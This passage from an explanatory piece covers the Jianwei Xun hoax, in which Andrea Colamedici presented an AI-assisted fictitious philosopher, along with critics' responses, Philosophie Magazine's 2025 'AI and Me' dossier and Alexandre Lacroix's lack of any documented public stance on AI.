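Three days after the disclosure, Limón (2025) complained in the *El País* article *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist* that Colamedici had invented a biography to make the deception convincing and that the book nowhere mentioned AI. *El País* withdrew its March article. Limón also said that the concealment violated European law on AI. This legal claim is the weakest part of the complaint, because the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act were not yet in force in April 2025. They also exempt text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody takes editorial responsibility.

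Colamedici replies that a book about manipulation needed a demonstration. He wanted to show how stories acquire authority as well as describe it, so he created one and let it gain authority. He told La Nación that he had thought for a long time about whether this was legitimate, and that some people might see it as a fraud. He considers it an artistic and philosophical intervention in a long tradition. He admits that inventing a person with a specific cultural identity risked stereotyping, and says he tried to avoid this by making Xun a hybrid figure. In the New York Times article *A.I. Can Trick You* (2025), he described the project as a "performance" meant to show the danger of "cognitive apathy", which sets in when people leave their thinking to machines.

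It worked as a demonstration, since within three months an invented author had a newspaper interview, favourable reviews and a place in a policy debate. It was less successful as an experiment. Researchers who deceive their subjects normally decide in advance when to tell them the truth, but Colamedici does not seem to have told anyone until Minardi was close to finding out. He also had no result in mind that would have counted against him, because nobody would have concluded that invented philosophers are harmless if the book had sold only 70 copies.

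Emilio Carelli, the director of *L'Espresso*, defended the book in an opinion piece that Limón quotes. If its theses are correct, or have at least started a serious debate, he asked, does it matter whether AI had a part in writing them? He is right about the arguments, which are as good or bad as they were before 4 April. But some readers presumably also trusted the book's supposed author because he was said to have spent years shaping narratives for global institutions, and so would know things about manipulation that they did not. They lost that reason when they learned that he and his clients had never existed.

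Other critics were less interested in the ethics. Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain, whose comment the Berkman Klein Center (2025) reproduced, called the affair "performance art, or simply marketing" done under a pen name. A reader commenting on *Jianwei Xun* (2025), a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, compared it to the Sokal affair of 1996, when the physicist Alan Sokal got a cultural theory journal to print deliberate nonsense. The comparison only partly fits, because Sokal exposed his own hoax and wanted readers to see that the article was worthless, whereas Colamedici stands by the theses of *Hypnocratie* and says it would hurt him if people who had admired them now thought less of them.

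Xun continued to appear in public after the disclosure. In June 2025 *Le Grand Continent* announced a public evening on the affair, featuring a conversation between Xun and Roberto Saviano, the Italian author of *Gomorrah*, followed by a round table of seven academics and writers. Lacroix was not on the programme, although his magazine had the French rights. That autumn the fashion and art magazine *Purple* printed *hypnocracy*, an essay by Xun (2025), in its Analog Issue, with a note explaining that Xun was the joint creation of Colamedici and language models.

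### "AI and Me"

In September 2025, *Philosophie Magazine* devoted a 26-page dossier in issue 192, *L'IA et moi* ("AI and Me"), to readers' own use of AI. The introduction describes a familiar pattern, seen earlier with the web, email, the smartphone and social networks. People see a new technology coming and resist it, partly out of laziness, then feel that they will have to learn to work all over again and fit the new tool into their daily lives. The dossier is about how to do this sensibly and with enough distance.

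The catalogue entry for the dossier lists no authors, so it is unclear whether Lacroix wrote any of the articles. If he was still editorial director that month, he was responsible for the whole dossier, but he did not necessarily share its opinions.

The introduction treats the adoption of AI as more or less settled. That was reasonable for office life in 2025, when refusing to use AI was becoming about as difficult as refusing email had been. The comparison with earlier technologies is less convincing. Email and smartphones changed how quickly people sent their words and to whom, but ChatGPT can supply the words, so its users may stop deciding what to say. Colamedici had warned of this danger in the spring.

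By August 2026, French magazines had turned to whether an AI might be conscious. Loïc Hecht (2026) took up the question for *Revue21* in *IA quelqu'un ?*, a pun on the French for "Is anybody there?" Hecht, who spent seven years writing his book *La Simulation*, had used ChatGPT since its release to tighten paragraphs and test transitions. He had come to take for granted that it outdoes people at nearly every imaginable mental task. During one long conversation, he felt that it was confiding in him. He compares his dizziness to that of Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who declared in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Hecht also wonders what people might owe AI, which the September 2025 dossier had presented as a tool to master.

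### 2026 and the question of risk

Programs that can edit and draft prose affect Lacroix's work as a novelist and co-founder of a writing school, but he has made no known statement about what they mean for writers. No article, talk or interview of his about AI from 2026 is on record.

Lacroix has no documented public position on AI regulation, catastrophic risk (the possibility that advanced AI could cause harm on the scale of a whole society or worse) or alignment (the problem of making AI systems act as their designers intend). He may still have discussed these topics. His co-authors on Cairn.info include Miguel Benasayag and Mark Hunyadi, philosophers who have criticised the power of digital technology, but the listing does not show when he published with them or on what subjects.

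Colamedici has been more forthcoming, telling La Nación that uncritical use of AI, without serious political measures, could make people think alike to an extremely dangerous degree, and that societies should not leave their vital sectors to private AI companies. Lacroix published Colamedici's book and interviewed him, but that does not show that the two share the same politics.

Lacroix's latest known signed article is *Qu'est-ce que l'inconscient ?* ("What Is the Unconscious?"), from the magazine's December 2025 issue. In it, he follows a disagreement through Nietzsche, Freud and Jung about whether the unconscious is the most personal part of an individual or something the whole human species shares.
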